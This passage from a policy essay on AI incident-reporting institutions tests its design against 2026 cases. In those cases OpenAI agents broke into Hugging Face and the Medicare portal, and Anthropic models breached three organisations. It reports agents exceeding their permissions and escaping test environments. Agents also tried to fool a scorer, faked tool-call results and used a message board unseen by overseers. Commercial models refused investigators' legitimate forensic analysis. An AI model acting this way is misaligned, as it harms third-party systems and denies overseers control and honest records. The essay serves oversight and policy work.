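The separate learning body could open soonest, because most of it needs contracts rather than legislation. A software firm could describe its own mistakes to the body without telling the people who might punish them. But the body would have no direct power over companies that refuse to join, and the railway system's experience suggests that there could be many. It could publish its March results, warn every deployer it can find and send the public evidence to a regulator, but if no regulator has authority over C, the model would stay as it is. The body's records would also be incomplete, because regulators would receive the most serious reports and might be slow to share them.

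The public authority could obtain C's customer list and, after a hearing, restrict how C supplies the model. It would also have a fuller record of serious incidents. But A, B and the software firm would be less frank with it, because their lawyers would read every message to an organisation that can restrict the firms' products. The outside operator would have to remove identities before passing on reports, so the authority might receive a useful warning and be unable to question the reporter. The authority would need a new law, and a later government could weaken it by leaving its seats empty. It would also have little power outside the country.

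A country could start with the learning body and add the authority later. The confidential reports already collected would have to stay with the learning body, even if one of them contained the best evidence against Developer C. If the new authority could open them, people asked to make confidential reports afterwards would have little reason to trust the promise of confidentiality.

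## Testing the design on three incidents of 2026

Like the invented Developer C, real developers were slow to tell people about failures in 2026. During tests and training at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems, which neither company had intended. Enough dates are now public to consider what the proposed institution would have changed in three of these cases.

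The time before a victim hears of an incident has two parts. *Delay in detecting* lasts from the event until somebody at the responsible company realises what happened. *Delay in telling* lasts from that moment until the company informs the people affected. Reporting deadlines usually start at discovery, so they can shorten only the delay in telling. They may lengthen the delay in detecting, because a company can avoid the deadline by not searching its logs.

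### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The right-hand column is a judgement about what the institution could have done.

| Date | What people knew or did | What the institution could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. | A near-miss report would have given other developers six weeks' warning. |
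| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. | Nothing, unless OpenAI chose to report it |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software server. They take it offline and keep its storage. | Very little, because evaluations restart on July 7 |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. | Nothing; ordinary disclosure worked |
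| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face. | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it detected earlier that week. It does not know which model was responsible. | A common channel could have compared the two companies' evidence. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data are affected. | The same |
| July 19 | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. | An earlier match might have prevented this activity. |
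| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and tells Hugging Face. | Nothing |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the intrusion. | Nothing |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it with its own agents. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Because nearly all of the delay was in detection, a legal duty to notify would have saved a few hours at most.

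Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Some of its staff knew about the message board in May, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. The institution is meant to combine what developers, deployers and users know. Here the knowledge was divided inside one company, and no outside channel can do much about that.

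A report on July 5 would probably have come too late to prevent the escape. The institution would have had two days before the evaluations restarted, and the agents then escaped through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had closed. JFrog heard about the earlier flaw promptly. A vulnerability report like that helps the supplier write a patch, but other developers may not learn from it that their own agents might find and use such a flaw, so the incident catalogue should include that warning.

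The common channel would have been most useful between July 16 and July 20. The two companies were already in touch on July 17, but OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim, which was the wrong question. When they compared notes on July 20, they quickly found the connection, because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. If Hugging Face had that name by July 16, sending it to a coordinator would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the evaluation before July 19, when the agents gained further control of OpenAI's own systems.

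Hugging Face's investigators needed an AI model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried refused because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. They ran an open-weight model on their own computers instead, and they advise other companies to have one ready. The institution could run such a model for members that cannot run their own, or arrange with developers to exempt approved responders from these refusals.

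### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, and they took no payment for it. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days on OpenAI's premises, during which they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

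They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Information about this aim is valuable to other developers, and Hugging Face could not have worked it out from its own logs, which record an intruder's actions but not its reasoning.

The investigators could not determine who at OpenAI knew what, or when. The agreement excluded OpenAI's investigation process, safeguards and planned repairs from their review. OpenAI also set the dates they would cover, and nearly everything they reviewed was from July 7 or later, after the warnings of May and June. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account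 of the June 27 decision not to stop the evaluation.

Even within this remit, the first visit was too short. OpenAI had planned for two days, then twice invited the investigators back to deal with gaps in the data, and the investigators revised their findings substantially each time. Preserved logs made these revisions possible, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, with no time for each action, and container resets had wiped some fragments. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of at least one tool call, apparently as small tests. An institution that requires companies to keep logs should also require them to store the logs where the agents cannot write to them, and it should compare those logs with the victim's.

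The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but say they might have missed some. The institution would do better to use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of that model's findings.

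Wijk and colleagues call the arrangement an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for restrictive terms and suggests that, after sufficiently severe incidents, the law should compel the kind of access the transport safety board has. METR wants later investigations to also look for root causes in a model's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts this could take weeks or months. A short first investigation could still establish the basic facts early.

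A prosecutor may learn more about who knew what. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) served OpenAI with a subpoena about the intrusion. The subpoena also covers any other July incident in which the company's models or agents entered a system without authorisation. It would not cover the next case, which happened in June.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Researchers use the portal to look up totals, and it held no patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The case matters here because the news took so long to arrive.

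On November 23, the government tabled in parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened on the receiving side. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents.

| Date | What people knew or did | What the institution could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the portal, and no government system detects it. | Nothing |
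| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the access after a review of past test and training runs. | A duty to notify would have started here. |
| September 1 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles and does not mention it. | The same duty would have required notice before this meeting. |
| September 10, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | A staffed channel would have acknowledged the report at once. |
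| September 11, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox. | The same |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability and report the matter to the national cybersecurity centre. | A coordinator could have told the centre on the first day. |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it. | The same |
| September 24 | The government announces the breach. | The parties could have agreed on a date in advance. |

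Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage, is the source for the September 1 meeting. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* is the source for the referral to the cybersecurity centre.

By the dates usually quoted, 84 days passed between the access and OpenAI's email. Detection took up to 55 of those days, and notification took at least 29. (The real total is 83, because the access happened on June 18 in universal time, when it was already June 19 in Canberra.) The public heard 14 days after the email.

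OpenAI found this incident only because it had kept its logs. Neither OpenAI nor the agency had noticed anything in June, and OpenAI started looking for older incidents after the Hugging Face intrusion. If it had deleted the logs after 30 days, they would have been gone on July 18, two days before it linked its agents to that intrusion, and the access might never have been discovered.

A duty to notify would have had the clearest effect after August 12. From that date, OpenAI's staff knew how to make a government server carry out a stranger's instructions, and the agency did not. An attacker who found the same weakness could have used it throughout those 29 days. So a developer should not wait until it understands its own agent's behaviour before telling the system's owner, who can start repairs with much less information.

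Even with faster notice from OpenAI, the inbox would still have been checked once a day and the report would still have taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The wording of the email may have contributed to that delay. OpenAI announced a "security vulnerability" and explained further down that its model had already used it. The agency's staff then checked that the weakness was real, as people normally do with a vulnerability report. In the institution's terms, this was both an incident and a vulnerability. If OpenAI had filled in a form whose first question was whether someone had already gained access, the report would have gone to different people.

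The emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. A coordinator would have had both sides agree on a publication date.

### Anthropic's three organisations

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

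If the earliest breach was in April, between 91 and 120 days passed before the announcement. We can't tell how much of that time went to detecting the breaches and how much to disclosing them without knowing when Anthropic's staff first recognised each breach and when they privately told each organisation. A company that found three old breaches on July 28 and published on July 30 would deserve praise, but not if it had known since May. The institution should therefore ask for three dates on its form: when the event happened, when somebody at the company recognised it, and when the company told each affected party.

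Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases and find its incidents, though the timing alone does not establish this. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Anthropic says it found no Australian cases.

A common channel would probably have helped most with the 15 systems. Their owners may have had no connection with the three organisations or with Anthropic, and a company can only notify people it can identify. A coordinator could have asked the service that distributed the package to warn everyone who downloaded it. An outside investigator could have checked whether three was the full number, if Anthropic had kept its logs since April.

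### The deadlines applied to the same dates

The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule, leaving aside whether the rule covers the incident. Because Anthropic's discovery dates are uncertain, the last column counts backwards from July 30.

| Rule | Hugging Face, discovered July 20 | Medicare portal, discovered by August 12 | Earliest discovery that would put Anthropic's July 30 disclosure in time |
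|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | July 23 | August 15 | July 27 |
| SAFE draft, four business days | July 24 | August 18 | July 24 |
| EU duty on general-purpose models, five days for a cybersecurity breach | July 25 | August 17 | July 25 |
| California, 15 days | August 4 | August 27 | July 15 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face well before any of these dates. In the Medicare case, its email came two weeks after the latest deadline and nearly four weeks after the earliest. But few of these rules applied, because New York's law was not yet in force and SAFE was only a draft.

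Coverage is a bigger problem than timing. All three incidents would be reportable under SAFE as unauthorised access. Under the American definition, only the deception clause could apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small. The Hugging Face incident is the best candidate, since agents faked entries in their own transcripts. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents meant to trick an automatic scorer, not people, and OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The clause probably would not cover the Medicare incident, because the agent got round a government agency's controls, not those of its own developer.

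The European duty on general-purpose models probably covered the Hugging Face incident, but it is doubtful whether reading file names and health totals on an Australian server would count as a serious breach. Article 73 would probably not have covered any of the three incidents, even if it had clearly been in force, because a developer's internal test is not a high-risk product on the market.

The warnings of May, June and early July seem not to have been reportable under any of these laws. They were near misses inside one company. SAFE might have covered one of them, but only if the company had noticed it at the time. In that incident, on May 26, agents used other people's leaked passwords to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident had no connection with the July attack.

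A report to the authorities in California or Brussels would also have done little for the victims, since neither runs the Medicare portal. Of the four rules in the table, only SAFE would also require the company to notify affected organisations as soon as possible. A general duty should require this too, and the institution should step in when the company cannot find the right person to notify.

### How OpenAI answered its critics

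Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. On October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

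Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, send them regular updates, and search its records back to November 2025 for other breaches. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting. That commitment means little without a definition of what must be reported, since OpenAI could support a law like California's and still not have to report the Medicare incident to anyone.

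His point about partial information is a good argument for a short first notice with compulsory amendments. When the government announced the breach, Marles said that the agents' visits to three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration details and survey totals from a Victorian health reporting system. The company then added a case involving a fire history service in New South Wales. Without these later disclosures, the public record would still be wrong.

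OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face criticism focuses on detection. Automatic monitors now read its models' written reasoning and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company tested the claim on an incident it already understood, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. On June 27, an alert did reach the right people, and they decided to let the evaluation continue.

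OpenAI also admits that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its safety or security categories, and it is working out which teams must respond and who may stop a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, although Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

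The matter is still open in Australia. Information Age reported that by December the breach had strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. The tabled emails became public because a senator asked for them and parliament could publish them, so outsiders know the minute when a clerk opened OpenAI's message. There is no comparable public record of the 29 days before OpenAI sent it.

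### A deadline for looking back

The hospital's patient noticed the wrong letter immediately, but another patient might have glanced at it, closed it and said nothing. Suppose the software firm finds the hidden instructions on October 20, searches its older logs for them, and discovers that the assistant showed six more letters to the wrong people in September and that nobody complained. Without the search, the six people whose letters were shown would never find out, and no reporting deadline would start.

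The institution should therefore set a deadline for finding victims as well as for notifying them. Once a company confirms an incident, it would have perhaps 30 days to search its existing logs for the same pattern, and would notify each new victim as it found them. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is feasible for a large developer. It documented the Medicare access no more than 23 days after connecting its agents with Hugging Face, in a review that covered billions of runs. A small software firm has far fewer logs but may have nobody to search them, so the institution might have to supply the search terms or do the search itself.
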